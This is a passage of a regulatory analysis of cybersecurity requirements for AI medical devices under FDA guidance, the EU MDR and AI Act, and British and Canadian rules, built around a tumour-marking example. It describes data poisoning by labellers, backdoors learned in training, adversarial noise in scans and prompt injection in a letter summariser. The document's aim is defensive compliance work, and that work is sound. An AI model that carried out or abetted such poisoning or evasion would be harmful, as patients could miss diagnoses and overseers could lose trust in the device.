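FDA recommends that devices authenticate information, including their input data. This means proving that the information came from a trusted source and that nobody altered it on the way. Even without relying on the 2025 draft, a reviewer can therefore ask how a tumour-marking program verifies that a scan is genuine. The reviewer can also ask where the training scans came from, because FDA wants the threat model to cover the supply chain.

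The amount of cybersecurity documentation depends on cybersecurity risk. FDA's separate guidance on device software bases its documentation level on a different kind of risk, and FDA warns against using that level for cybersecurity. A program that only checks whether a scan is sharp enough to read has a small software risk, because a fault means the patient has to repeat the scan. But if the program can write to the image archive and retrains every month on scans from 200 hospitals, its cybersecurity risk may be large. A program that plans radiation doses on an isolated computer could have a large software risk and a small cybersecurity risk.

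FDA makes a similar point about how often to issue patches. A connected thermometer is less likely to hurt someone than a connected surgical robot, but an attacker may be able to use the thermometer to reach other devices.

An application should include four kinds of "architecture view", which are diagrams with explanations:

- the whole system and its connections
- how updates reach the device
- how the device resists attacks that could harm many patients at once
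- how it protects each function that an attack could make unsafe, called a security use case view

The number of security use case views depends on the device. FDA expects fewer for a system with only a USB port than for one with network or cloud access. If a view doesn't apply, the manufacturer should explain why.

The multi-patient view is particularly relevant to a trained model, but FDA describes it in terms of connectivity. Its example is a network of bedside monitors that all restart at once, leaving too few staff to watch the patients. A backdoor learned in training could affect every copy of a program even if the copies never connect to each other. A manufacturer that follows FDA's description literally could omit this risk, so it should add the shared model to the diagram.

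A larger gap is that a retrained model seems to qualify for a shorter security filing, even though retraining can introduce new poisoned data. FDA accepts this shorter filing when a manufacturer applies to change a cyber device and the change is unlikely to affect cybersecurity. One of its examples is a change to an algorithm that leaves the architecture, software structure and connectivity alone, which seems to describe retraining exactly. The filing would refer to the earlier monitoring plan, report any critical vulnerabilities and the repair of any that posed uncontrolled risks, and include a bill of materials. None of this would show that the manufacturer was using a new labelling contractor. FDA does say that it will consider known cybersecurity concerns whatever the type of change, so a manufacturer with new data sources should describe them anyway.

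### Seven risks in the 2025 draft

Section XII of the draft adds AI to the general cybersecurity recommendations. FDA lists seven examples of AI risks that an attacker could cause or make worse. The table applies them to the tumour-marking program, and only the names in the left column are FDA's.

| Risk | What an attacker might do | What could narrow the analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Bribe a labeller to mark tumours as healthy tissue | Two people label each scan independently |
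| Model inversion or stealing | Query the program to copy it or learn about the training scans | Nobody can describe a resulting injury to a patient |
| Model evasion (manipulated inputs) | Alter a scan before the program reads it | The program refuses scans without a valid signature from the scanner |
| Data leakage | Copy training scans or patients' scans | The device stores no scans, and the training set contains no names |
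| Overfitting | Add forged data so that the model copes badly with slightly different scans | The poisoning analysis already covers access to the training data |
| Model bias | Mislabel children's scans so that the program misses their tumours | The access is the same as for poisoning, but children still need a separate test |
| Performance drift | Gradually change incoming scans until accuracy falls | The model is locked, so the scans cannot retrain it, though they can still mislead it |

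FDA's list of seven risks mixes attacks with their effects. Poisoning is an attack, whereas bias can result from poisoning, from a manipulated input or from no attack at all. A manufacturer that analyses each risk separately will describe the same access to the same training set several times. It would do better to organise the analysis by what an attacker can access, as in an attack tree, and then check that it covers all seven risks.

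Prompt injection is not among FDA's seven examples, but FDA says that they are not exhaustive. The maker of a letter summariser therefore can't use the omission as a reason to ignore the easiest attack on its device.

The draft recommends that an application include AI-specific additions to the usual security documents, a security use case view that covers AI, and a description of controls against data leakage, such as access control, encryption and removing patients' identities. The manufacturer should also explain why its testing suits the model's risks. FDA's minimum is fuzz testing, which feeds the device malformed or unexpected data, and penetration testing, in which testers try to break in.

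Fuzz testing and penetration testing are both useful, but neither shows whether the model withstands the main attacks on it. A fuzz test might send the program a scan with a corrupted header or an impossible size to see whether it crashes. A manipulated scan is a valid file, so the program can pass the fuzz test and still miss the tumour. Penetration testers may find a way into the image archive, but they won't find a backdoor in the model unless someone asks them to look for one. In its 2026 guidance, FDA asks for the scope, duration and methods of penetration tests, so reviewers can see whether the testers examined the training system or only the installed product. Testing the model with altered scans and likely backdoor triggers is additional work.

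### Suggested controls and their costs

FDA suggests controls for manufacturers to consider, and some fit their threats better than others. Against poisoning, it suggests validating and cleaning the data, looking for anomalies, checking hashes and using adversarial training. The first three are direct responses to the threat, but adversarial training in its usual form does not correct false labels.

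For forged data that cause overfitting or bias, FDA suggests controls including differential privacy, which limits how much the model can reveal about any one record. It can also limit the influence of a single false record, although FDA warns that it may reduce accuracy. Secure multi-party computation is a stranger suggestion because it lets several hospitals train a model together without revealing their data to each other, which makes forged data harder to find, as federated learning does. Watermarking a model can prove who owns it but would not keep forged data out.

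For forged data, FDA also suggests monitoring the model's performance continuously. Elsewhere in the draft, it says that it generally does not require a monitoring plan in a 510(k), an application that compares a new device with one already on the market. The Congressional Research Service reports that most AI-enabled devices have reached the market this way. Submitting a monitoring plan would therefore be optional for many manufacturers.

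FDA's advice on manipulated inputs is more careful. FDA suggests adversarial training and strict input checks, but asks manufacturers to explain how they handle any loss of accuracy. A manufacturer can therefore accept that the threat is real and still reject adversarial training. If its tests show that the retrained model would miss more cancers, it can submit that result with evidence that signed scans control the same threat.

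### When a manufacturer can leave a threat out

Section 524B covers AI threats that affect the security of a cyber device or a related system. Under the 2026 guidance, an AI threat needs analysis if the threat model shows how it could make the device unsafe or ineffective. The draft applies to any device with an AI model, but calls for additions only "where there are unique considerations related to AI cybersecurity". A threat such as deletion of the program's marks needs only the ordinary security documents.

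The best reasons for leaving a threat out are specific to the device. The manufacturer can show that nobody outside a small, supervised group could reach the data, or that the attack could not injure a patient. If it can show with a test result that a conventional control blocks the route, it keeps the threat in the file and leaves out only the extra control.

A manufacturer cannot argue that a device is unconnected if it has a USB port, and the lack of a connection would not address data poisoning anyway. A manufacturer can leave a security task to the hospital only if the hospital is able to carry it out. FDA recommends that manufacturers consider including security tasks passed to users in usability tests. A patient at home, for example, is unlikely to be able to check where an image came from.

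A manufacturer also cannot rely on FDA having accepted an older device without the analysis. In a 510(k), FDA compares the new device with the older one, but it also considers new threats and changes in the environment. FDA gives the example of alarm software for a central nursing station that lacks the encryption needed against a recently identified threat. FDA may ask for more data and, if they are inadequate, would probably refuse to find the new software equivalent to the old. The same could happen with an AI device, even if FDA never asked about manipulated scans when it reviewed the device's 2021 predecessor.

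### What recognition of CR515 changes

FDA also keeps a list of recognised consensus standards, which manufacturers can use to support an application. It added CR515, AAMI's report on security threats to machine learning, effective 19 February 2026. In the notice for an earlier update to the list, FDA (2023) said recognition helps manufacturers "who elect to declare conformity". A manufacturer can declare that it followed CR515 instead of developing and defending its own method, but it does not have to use the report.

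A declaration is most useful when a standard contains a test with a clear result, such as whether electrical leakage stays below a set maximum. CR515 describes threats and ways to reduce them. If a manufacturer declared that it had followed CR515, a reviewer would know that the team had considered those threats, but would know little about how well it had controlled them. The manufacturer would still have to submit the threat model and the test results.

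Although using CR515 is optional, the quality compliance adviser Eric Henry told Arnett that he expects manufacturers to have to show that they have incorporated its considerations. Henry has seen FDA staff cite recognised standards, or paste text from them, in inspection findings and in deficiency letters, which tell applicants what is missing. This is one consultant's experience with recognised standards in general, since CR515 had only just joined the list. Still, it is a good reason to compare the threat model with CR515 before applying, even without declaring conformity.

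### What reviewers have started to ask

Hogan Lovells reports a "dramatic increase" in FDA's cybersecurity questions about AI-enabled devices since the 2025 draft and CR515 appeared. The questions cover data poisoning, control of data and access to personal information. Some companies were surprised to get detailed questions about products with only a single USB port, or products for which FDA had never asked for cybersecurity documents.

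The law firm gives no figures, and it sells advice to companies in this position. Its account is still plausible because it matches FDA's published position. A USB port is enough to meet the internet condition in section 524B, so the companies were probably surprised because they understood "connected" in its everyday sense. The training data matters more than the port for poisoning, since a device with one USB port may contain a model trained on images from the open web.

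Public records are a poor guide to which answers satisfied reviewers. FDA publishes summaries for most devices it authorises, including those authorised through 510(k) or De Novo, the route for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. The 2025 draft recommends that summaries describe the model, how the device uses it, the training and test data, the uncertainty of its results, and plans for updates. That list omits security controls, and manufacturers can withhold trade secrets. A device may therefore have provenance checks even if its summary doesn't mention them.

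Hospitals can ask for more than the summary contains. Henry recommends that they review the manufacturer's threat model and software bill of materials, and ask what the manufacturer assumed about data inputs and what happens if the model's behaviour changes after an update.

### Is FDA applying a draft as if it were final?

Given the timing of the new questions, critics could complain that reviewers are treating the 2025 draft as settled policy. That would be a problem because FDA issues drafts to collect objections. If manufacturers already have to follow section XII, FDA has less reason to correct the section's weaker suggestions, and a small company may pay for adversarial training that its device doesn't need.

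The evidence for the complaint is indirect. Hogan Lovells links the questions to the draft but does not accuse FDA of misusing it, and Henry's examples involve recognised standards. A question about poisoning is also weak evidence, because a reviewer can base it on the supply chain recommendations in the final guidance. A demand for something found only in the draft, such as an explanation of the accuracy lost through adversarial training, would be stronger evidence. A manufacturer that receives such a demand can ask which legal requirement it supports and propose another way to meet that requirement.

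In *Regulatory must reads* (Stowe, 2026), a regulatory specialist at the testing company Eurofins makes the related complaint that FDA's device centre is making greater use of "Level 2" guidance, which takes effect without a chance to comment first. FDA issued the February 2026 cybersecurity guidance under this procedure, but the complaint has less force there because the revision mainly aligned the text with new quality system rules.

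FDA has been slow to finalise the draft. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* placed it on the B-list, for documents that FDA publishes if resources permit. In April 2026 the device centre's director, Michelle Tarver, said that staff were reviewing comments on it (MedTech Dive, 2026). It has since moved up to the top priorities for fiscal 2027, which ends on 30 September 2027, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2 October 2026). The same list includes a first draft of guidance on generative AI. These are goals, and one of the seven final documents on the list is left over from the year before.

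A manufacturer that plans to apply in late 2027 may face a final version that differs from the draft. The draft already needs updating because it refers readers to the 2023 cybersecurity guidance, which FDA has replaced twice.

### The case for asking early

FDA offers manufacturers feedback through its Q-Submission programme before they submit an application. Citeline's *FDA Drops Draft Guidance For AI-Enabled Medical Device Developers* reports that the agency wants manufacturers of AI-enabled devices to engage "early and often". According to the draft guidance, this is especially useful for new technology and new validation methods.

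Timing matters more for a trained model than for most software. A programmer can add a missing signature check late in development, but nobody can reliably reconstruct who labelled 50,000 scans if the contractor kept no records. If a reviewer asks for those records after the manufacturer has applied, the manufacturer may have to relabel the scans and retrain the model. The best time for a manufacturer to ask the regulator which records it expects is therefore before labelling starts.

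Waiting for a clinical trial may be too late, because the manufacturer will usually have trained the model by then. FDA also recommends less security documentation for an application to run a trial than for one to sell the device. For a trial, it recommends architecture views and a consent form that mentions cybersecurity risks. It considers security test reports helpful but doesn't specifically recommend them. Approval of a trial is therefore weak evidence that FDA will accept the security case for the finished product.

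Asking takes time and may draw attention to a threat that the reviewer would not have raised. MedTech Dive reports that staff cuts at the device centre affected experts in AI and digital health, although some employees returned. But given the questions that Hogan Lovells describes, a manufacturer can't count on reviewers overlooking poisoning.

A manufacturer is likely to get a more useful answer from FDA by describing its data and planned controls than by asking "Do we need to address poisoning?", to which FDA is likely to just say yes. For example, it could explain that three hospitals supply all its scans under contract, that two radiologists label each one, and that it plans to keep provenance records and test every patient group separately. It could then ask whether FDA sees any reason to require more for a locked model, and what would change if it later used customers' scans for retraining.

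## What European, British and other regulators expect

A binding European Union law lists attacks on AI that appear only in a draft in the United States, but that part of the law does not apply to medical devices until 2 August 2028. Until then, a manufacturer selling a tumour-marking program in Europe has to satisfy the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which covers information security but not the risks specific to AI. After that, it has to satisfy both laws.

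### Security under the Medical Device Regulation

Annex I of the MDR sets out the safety and performance requirements for devices. Under section 17.2, manufacturers must develop software according to the state of the art, taking account of risk management, "including information security". Section 17.4 requires them to set minimum requirements for hardware, networks and security measures, and section 18.8 covers unauthorised access.

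The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), made up of representatives of the member states, explains how to meet these requirements in its *Guidance on Cybersecurity for medical devices* (2019), usually called MDCG 2019-16. Its guidance is not legally binding. *MDCG 2019-16* (2026), a guide by the consultancy OpenRegulatory, still treated the July 2020 revision as current in August 2026, so the guidance is older than the EU's law on AI.

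The MDR defines risk as ISO 14971 does, by the probability and severity of harm, but nobody can estimate the probability of an attack. MDCG therefore assumes that somebody might eventually find and use any exploitable vulnerability, and regards such a vulnerability as enabling reasonably foreseeable misuse. A manufacturer can't leave a weakness out of its file just because nobody has attacked it yet. It can still argue that the weakness is not exploitable in its device, which for poisoning means showing who can reach the training data.

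This extends misuse to include attacks, and MDCG's examples show that the boundary between misuse and intended use depends on the setting. Entering data from an unsecured memory stick can be foreseeable misuse, while loading X-rays from a CD may be the intended use. An altered X-ray on that CD would reach the model even when staff used the device as intended, so better instructions for staff would not keep it out.

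MDCG wants one risk management process that includes special methods for security. The safety file can list a generic hazard without describing every attack that could cause it. For the tumour-marking program, an altered scan, a poisoned training set and a swapped model file could all come under one entry for a missed tumour. This keeps the safety file readable, but the security file has to list the three attacks separately because they need different controls.

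The guidance also lists 18 security capabilities, including automatic logoff, malware protection and physical locks. All are conventional controls, and none would stop a contract labeller from marking a tumour as healthy tissue. Manufacturers must consider this kind of data poisoning because of the phrase "state of the art", which MDCG takes to mean that they should base their decisions on standards, guidance and publicly available science. So many poisoning experiments have been published that the maker of an imaging model can hardly claim to be unaware of the risk. However, nothing in Annex I would remind a team that had overlooked it.

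MDCG is firmer about the hospital's role, saying that a device should not rely on security controls in its surroundings, although the manufacturer can state what it expects of those controls. It would therefore be hard to defend a tumour-marking program whose only protection against altered scans is the hospital's firewall.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689), the EU's general law on AI, has been in force since 1 August 2024, but its parts start to apply at different times. Its strictest product requirements are for "high-risk" systems. MDCG 2025-6, guidance written jointly with the EU's Artificial Intelligence Board, explains when a medical device falls into that group (MDCG, 2025). The AI system must be a device itself or a safety component of one, and it must require assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that checks devices before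 sale in Europe.

In practice this covers every device in MDR classes IIa, IIb and III, and a few in class I, the lowest. Software that informs a diagnosis is normally in class IIa or higher, so the tumour-marking program is high-risk. A model that a hospital builds for its own patients under the MDR's in-house exemption is not high-risk, though poisoned data would harm those patients just as much.

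The high-risk requirements were due to apply to medical devices on 2 August 2027. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), called the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved that date back a year. The legislators did this mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), updated by its research service in October 2026, also shows the Act taking full effect in 2028.

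Annex I of the AI Act lists product laws in two sections. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products covered by section A. Most of the Act does not apply to those in section B, where the product law is supposed to absorb equivalent requirements over time. The Omnibus moved machinery to section B but left medical devices in section A, so device manufacturers will have to meet the security article in the AI Act itself.

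A new Article 2(13) requires the European Commission to adopt further rules by 2 August 2027 that can limit particular AI Act requirements where a section A law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission could plausibly find that the MDR's risk management duties match much of the AI Act's, but it would have more trouble finding equal protection against data poisoning. According to MDCG, the device regulations do not explicitly address risks specific to AI, and the European Parliament and Council list vulnerability to attack among the risks for which the AI Act complements product law.

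Medical device manufacturers cannot use the new Article 42(3) to meet the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. Under that article, a high-risk system counts as meeting those requirements if it meets the conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products. But MDCG points out that the Cyber Resilience Act does not cover medical devices.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who thinks the AI Act overregulates, calls the Omnibus's changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that Brussels only bought time. That is about right for attacks on medical devices, since the Omnibus did not amend the article that lists those attacks. A Commission proposal of December 2025 to revise the MDR could bring a larger change. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), it would make the device regulations the primary framework for AI in medical devices.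 Because it is still a proposal, manufacturers can't plan on it as if it were law.

### Devices already on the market

The AI Act's high-risk requirements will not apply to a device that was on the EU market before 2 August 2028 unless its design changes significantly after that date. The European Parliament and Council explain that this depends on when the first unit was placed on the market. If the manufacturer lawfully sold one copy of the tumour-marking program in July 2028, it can keep selling the same type and model without a new certificate, as long as the design stays the same.

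This exemption favours locked models, and it may do so even when retraining would make the device safer. If the manufacturer discovers in 2029 that one hospital's labels were false, removes them and retrains the model, the new version is safer, but the manufacturer loses the exemption if the retraining counts as a significant change in design. The text does not settle whether it counts. The recital, an explanatory paragraph ahead of the articles, first requires the design to remain "unchanged" and then attaches the new duties only to a "significant" change. Retraining the same network without one hospital's data looks minor, but retraining it on scans from 200 customers looks much more significant.

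Even with the exemption, providers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Many European hospitals are public bodies, so a manufacturer that sells to them should find out whether they count as public authorities under this rule. The MDR applies throughout, so the manufacturer cannot ignore a known case of poisoning while it waits for an answer.

### What "where appropriate" leaves to the manufacturer

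Article 15(5) of the AI Act, which the European Commission's *Article 15* reproduces in full, contains three requirements of different strength. High-risk systems must withstand any "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a weakness to change how the system is used, what it produces or how well it works. The technical solutions must be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. And the solutions for vulnerabilities specific to AI must include, "where appropriate", measures against these attacks:

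- data poisoning, which manipulates the training data
- model poisoning, which manipulates pre-trained components used in training
- adversarial examples or model evasion, which are manipulated inputs
- confidentiality attacks

The list ends with "model flaws", which are not attacks. It doesn't include prompt injection, but the Act describes adversarial examples as inputs designed to cause the model to make a mistake, and a hidden instruction to leave out an allergy fits that description well enough.

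The law firm Lewis Silkin sees an element of proportionality in the article. The qualifier lets the manufacturer decide whether a listed attack calls for a measure specific to AI, and choose among measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control the attack. If the training data come from three supervised hospitals, provenance records and a separate test for each patient group may be enough, without a backdoor detector that flags clean scans.

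The words "where appropriate" in Article 15 of the EU AI Act don't remove the need to consider each attack. Article 11 requires technical documentation that demonstrates compliance, and a file that never mentions data poisoning cannot demonstrate that measures against it were inappropriate. A manufacturer that argues the Act doesn't require a written reason for every omitted measure is in a weak position before a notified body checking the file against the listed attacks, though Article 15 alone could be read that way.

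Conventional controls can count towards the requirement, because MDCG expects manufacturers to secure the underlying computer systems as well as AI-specific assets such as training data and trained models. Access control on the training server is therefore relevant evidence of protection against data poisoning, but it does not stop someone with permission to enter labels from entering false ones.

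The sentence on data poisoning in Article 15(5) covers attacks that try to manipulate the training data, whoever carries them out, so it includes insiders. A manufacturer might conclude otherwise because the article's opening requirement refers to an "unauthorised third party", which arguably does not describe a labeller under contract or a clinic that doctors its own photographs to get paid for surgery. But the phrase appears only in that requirement, and permission to label scans does not include permission to falsify them.

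Deliberate and accidental faults are hard to separate. Article 15(4) deals with errors, faults and inconsistencies, and Article 15(5) with attacks, so a wrong label falls under the first if it was a mistake and the second if it was deliberate. Machine-learning researchers draw the line less sharply. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) describes unintended changes in a model's output as the result of adversarial or non-adversarial factors affecting the model, its inputs or its training data. It also identifies shortcomings in Article 15 and calls for standards that bring the Article's terms closer to the research. Until then, a manufacturer can use one test for both paragraphs, since a model that misses tumours in children will fail it whether the mislabelling was accidental or deliberate.

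### How Article 9 limits the risks

*Article 9* (European Commission, text as of 27 July 2026) requires a risk management system for the whole life of a high-risk AI system. The manufacturer must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended, and evaluate risks under reasonably foreseeable misuse. A poisoned model causes harm during ordinary use, so the first duty covers it even if the attack isn't classed as misuse.

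Article 9(3) then narrows the task to risks that the manufacturer can reasonably reduce or eliminate through development or design, or by providing adequate technical information. This excludes few risks. For example, a manufacturer can't prevent a break-in at a customer's image archive, but it can make the program refuse unsigned scans and tell the hospital which protections the archive needs. Either measure is enough to keep the risk in scope.

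A manufacturer also cannot use Article 9(3) to leave backdoors out of its risk management just because no detector finds them all. The provision covers risks that design can reduce, and limiting each contributor's share of the data reduces the risk of backdoors. Article 9(3) also limits only "the risks referred to in this Article", so it does not limit the duty to be resilient in Article 15, which has its own test of what is appropriate.

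For the risks that remain in scope, the order of risk controls resembles the one in ISO 14971. The manufacturer must eliminate or reduce risks through design "as far as technically feasible", and must judge that the residual risk of each hazard and the overall residual risk are acceptable.

A manufacturer could reject adversarial training if it made the program miss more cancers. Such training is feasible, so the words "technically feasible" could require it if taken alone. But the manufacturer could cite Article 9(4), which requires attention to how measures interact and an appropriate balance between them, and Article 15(1), which requires accuracy as well as cybersecurity. The MDR leads to the same result, because its duty to reduce risks as far as possible does not extend to reductions that would harm the balance of benefit and risk.

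Two other paragraphs of Article 9 are directly relevant to poisoning. Article 9(8) requires testing against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the manufacturer defined beforehand. The manufacturer can set a maximum miss rate for each patient group, or a minimum accuracy on scans altered by a specified method, although nobody can set a sensible threshold for the probability of an attack. Article 9(9) requires the manufacturer to consider whether the system is likely to adversely affect people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. This includes the effects of poisoning, since children are an easy group to target when few hospitals supply their scans.

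The AI Act goes beyond ISO 14971 by covering risks to fundamental rights, including privacy. A manufacturer can omit membership inference, which reveals whether someone's scan was in the training set, from an ISO 14971 file if it injures nobody. The AI Act analysis must still include it, because it threatens privacy and the Act explicitly lists confidentiality attacks. A manufacturer that copies its American safety file into its European application will therefore leave risks to fundamental rights unaddressed.

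### One file for two laws

Article 9(10) lets manufacturers combine this work with the risk management that other EU law already requires, and Article 8(2) does the same for testing and documents. MDCG strongly encourages device manufacturers to do this. It notes that Article 11(2) requires a single set of technical documentation, so the tumour-marking program needs one file, in which the same analysis of poisoning is used to comply with both laws.

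The combined files must still contain everything the separate files would. The manufacturer can keep its ISO 14971 table and add an entry for false labels, but it must also record how it selected and checked its data, because the AI Act has its own requirements for data governance. These include examining the data for bias, though this may not reveal false labels.

MDCG 2025-6 reads more strictly than the Act on one point. It says that manufacturers of AI devices should implement measures to prevent data and model poisoning, without the Act's qualifier "where appropriate". A few sentences later, it refers more flexibly to solutions "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". The guidance is not binding and can't remove a qualifier from a law, but a manufacturer should still expect reviewers to quote the stricter sentence and be ready to explain why it left out any such measures.

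Notified bodies may not review every device's technical documentation before the device goes on sale. For classes IIa and IIb, they examine representative samples, and MDCG confirms that the same sampling rules apply to high-risk AI devices. If the notified body samples another product from the same category, a device may go on sale before anyone outside the company has checked its poisoning analysis. A certificate is therefore weaker evidence about a particular attack than hospitals might suppose.

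The Omnibus also affects which notified bodies can assess the AI requirements. Under the amended Article 43(3), notified bodies for medical devices can do so if an earlier review has confirmed certain competences, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. A new annex sorts their expertise by technology, with separate codes for systems that process images, generative systems and emerging types such as agentic AI. A manufacturer that later adds a language model to its tumour-marking program to write reports should ask whether its notified body covers both technologies.

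Model poisoning raises a further problem because a supplier holds the evidence. Article 25(4), which the Omnibus reworded, requires a written agreement between the manufacturer and anyone who supplies a model or component for a high-risk system. The agreement must specify the information and technical access the manufacturer needs to comply, and breaches can now lead to fines. It gives the manufacturer a legal basis for asking a supplier where its training data came from.

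The duty does not cover components offered to the public under a free and open-source licence, unless they are general-purpose AI models. An image encoder from a public library will usually be exempt. The manufacturer then has no supplier to question but remains responsible for whatever is in the encoder.

### Standards that are still late

A manufacturer that follows a harmonised standard listed in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Such a standard could be very useful for interpreting "where appropriate", because it might specify which evidence justifies leaving a measure out. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting standards on AI risk management (prEN 18228) and AI cybersecurity (prEN 18282), but following a draft does not give a manufacturer this presumption.

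Under the Omnibus, the Commission must ask for standards that help manufacturers meet the AI Act and their product law together. The European Parliament and Council say that these should build on the harmonised standards for each, so the joint standards have to wait for AI standards that are already late. The Commission must also publish guidelines by 1 August 2027, a year before the requirements apply, on combining the two risk management systems. A manufacturer that starts labelling scans in early 2027 will have to decide which records to keep before the joint standards or the guidelines are available.

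ISO 14971 is not enough on its own, because its definition of harm does not cover fundamental rights and its 2026 supplement for machine learning includes little about attacks.

### Britain, Canada and the international forum

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. Device law in Great Britain is based on the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which grew out of the older EU directives that the MDR replaced. The requirements taken from those directives include risk management and software validation but, unlike the MDR, do not explicitly mention information security. A manufacturer's duty to address poisoning therefore comes from its general duty to make the device safe.

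The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the British regulator, has tested AI products with their makers in a programme called the AI Airlock, which began in 2024. Its pilot covered invented statements in generated text, whether clinicians can understand a model's output, and monitoring after sale. This work is relevant to misuse, because a doctor who can't see why a summary is wrong is more likely to rely on it. It is much less useful against deliberate attacks. Monitoring that compares results over time would catch a sudden fall in accuracy, but if a backdoor was present from the first day, there would be no clean earlier results to compare against.

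Health Canada's *Pre-market guidance for machine learning-enabled medical devices* (2025) also approaches the problem through data and device performance. Health Canada asks manufacturers how they selected and managed their data and how they control risks such as bias and declining performance. Separate Canadian guidance from 2019 covers general security. A manufacturer that answers the data questions properly will have most of the provenance evidence needed for a poisoning analysis, even if it wrote the answers with bias in mind.

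The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), through which regulators coordinate their approaches, has published two relevant documents. One of them, *Principles and Practices for Medical Device Cybersecurity* (N60, 2020), covers threat modelling, security risk management and the division of responsibility between manufacturers, hospitals and others. MDCG described its own guidance as substantially aligned with a draft of N60, but objected to the term "shared responsibility". It preferred "joint responsibility", with the manufacturer's legal obligations unaffected. The difference matters for altered scans, because a manufacturer may be tempted to treat the archive as the hospital's responsibility and do nothing further about the risk.

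*Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (N88, 2025) has ten principles, one of which combines good software engineering with security. FDA, Health Canada and MHRA issued an earlier set in 2021 and, in the matching principle, called for practices that ensure the authenticity and integrity of data. That wording fits an intruder who edits the training set better than it fits a dishonest labeller, because the labels really did come from the labeller and nobody changed them afterwards.

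### Who has to raise the threat of poisoning

Suppose the tumour-marking program is a locked model, trained once on scans from partner hospitals, and its manufacturer applies to sell it in each jurisdiction without mentioning data poisoning in the file.

| Regime | What brings poisoning into the file | What the silent file means |
|---|---|---|
| EU, MDR only | The manufacturer's own assessment, under general duties on information security and the state of the art | A reviewer has to notice the gap and connect it to a general duty |
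| EU, with the AI Act from 2 August 2028 | The law, which lists the attack | The file does not show why measures were inappropriate |
| Great Britain | The manufacturer's own assessment, under general safety duties | A reviewer has to notice the gap, with less specific law to cite |
| Canada | The manufacturer's own assessment, with help from questions about data | Poor answers about the data may expose the gap |
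| IMDRF documents | General principles on security and data integrity | Nothing directly, because the documents bind nobody |

Only the AI Act requires manufacturers to treat poisoning as relevant unless they give a reason to set it aside. FDA's 2025 draft comes close because it also names the attack, but it is not binding. Elsewhere, the file covers poisoning only if the manufacturer's assessment identifies it or a reviewer asks about it.

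The difference is small for a team that already includes training data in its threat model, because it would submit much the same evidence everywhere: who supplied and labelled the scans, how many false examples one person could have added, and how the model performs in each patient group. The presumption matters most for a team whose threat model covers only the installed product. Under the MDR, that team could complete its whole risk process without being prompted to consider poisoning, whereas Article 15(5) of the AI Act mentions it by name, so the team would see it when checking its file against the law.

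A presumption also has a drawback. If every maker of an imaging model has to write about poisoning, some will copy a standard paragraph about encrypted storage and restricted access, and reviewers will learn to skim it. A manufacturer that found the threat through its own analysis would probably describe it better. But a manufacturer relying on its own analysis may miss the threat, and labelling records are hard to recreate later. The manufacturer of a program that will first reach the European market after August 2028 should keep those records from the start of labelling, even if it first applies in a country where nobody will ask for them.

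## Deciding whether existing controls are enough: a worked example

An intruder who can alter a CT scan in a hospital's archive can often alter the radiologist's report too. Changing "suspicious" to "benign" requires no mathematical skill, misleads everyone who reads the report, and works even in hospitals without AI. Someone who breaks into a manufacturer's training data may also be able to replace the finished model. Access control and integrity checks that keep the intruder out block both simple and sophisticated attacks. If they fail, a model that tolerates faint noise in scans gives patients little protection, because the intruder can choose a simpler attack.

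*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) makes the same argument about AI in general. It considers whether an attacker with a particular goal would prefer tiny changes to an input over an attack that involves no machine learning. Researchers had altered stop signs so that a self-driving car's vision system would misread them, but someone who wants a crash can put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, because the wind blows some over. The paper therefore questions the value of a model that resists tiny changes but reads ordinary signs less well. It reports finding no compelling example of a real product where an attacker would need a change that nobody could see.

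Similarly, every radiology program misses some tumours, so a hospital needs a way to catch misses whether or not someone caused them deliberately. Mirsky and colleagues, who hid lung cancers from both software and radiologists, also recommended conventional remedies, chiefly encrypted connections and scans digitally signed by the scanner. A manufacturer can reasonably start by assuming that conventional controls are enough, then ask what evidence would show otherwise.

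### Where conventional controls fall short

Access control does not stop attacks by people who are authorized to use the system. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* gives the example of an ophthalmologist who sticks a patterned patch on the camera lens so that an insurer's software finds disease in every eye. The camera would still sign each image as genuine. Altering a report would not work, because the insurer pays based on the software's output. An insurer can catch a doctor who submits another patient's photograph, since retinas and skin are nearly as distinctive as fingerprints, but adding faint noise to the correct patient's image leaves those features intact. Insurance fraud is therefore a reasonable example of the kind the 2018 paper was looking for.

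Some attacks are also harder to notice than a falsified report. Anyone who compares a falsified report with its scan can see the contradiction. If an attacker adds faint noise to a scan and the program misses a tumour, an investigator will probably see an ordinary software error. FDA's 2026 cybersecurity guidance describes a fault that the software team accepts because it appears only occasionally, and warns that an attacker could find it and trigger it continuously. Because a program normally misses some tumours, misses caused by an attacker can be accepted in the same way.

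Scale also matters, because a backdoor learned in training is present in every copy of the program, whereas someone who falsifies reports has to break into each hospital separately.

Finally, a hospital can end report tampering by closing the intruder's account, but this does not remove a weakness a model has learned. The manufacturer usually cannot remove it with a patch either.

Of the four problems, only the authorised user defeats access control. The other three make its failure more harmful or longer lasting. A threat with one of these features needs closer examination, but may still not need an AI-specific control.

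### Six tests

The six tests below draw on the standards, guidance and experiments described so far. No standards body or regulator has published them as a set.

| Test | Question | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Path to harm | Can the team describe how the attack would injure someone? | ISO 14971's chain from hazard to harm |
| Attacker's access | Who could reach the input, data or model, and how? | Pal and colleagues on where an attacker must intervene; FDA on threat modelling |
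| Coverage | Do conventional controls block every route, and do hospitals really use them? | Mirsky and colleagues on hospital networks |
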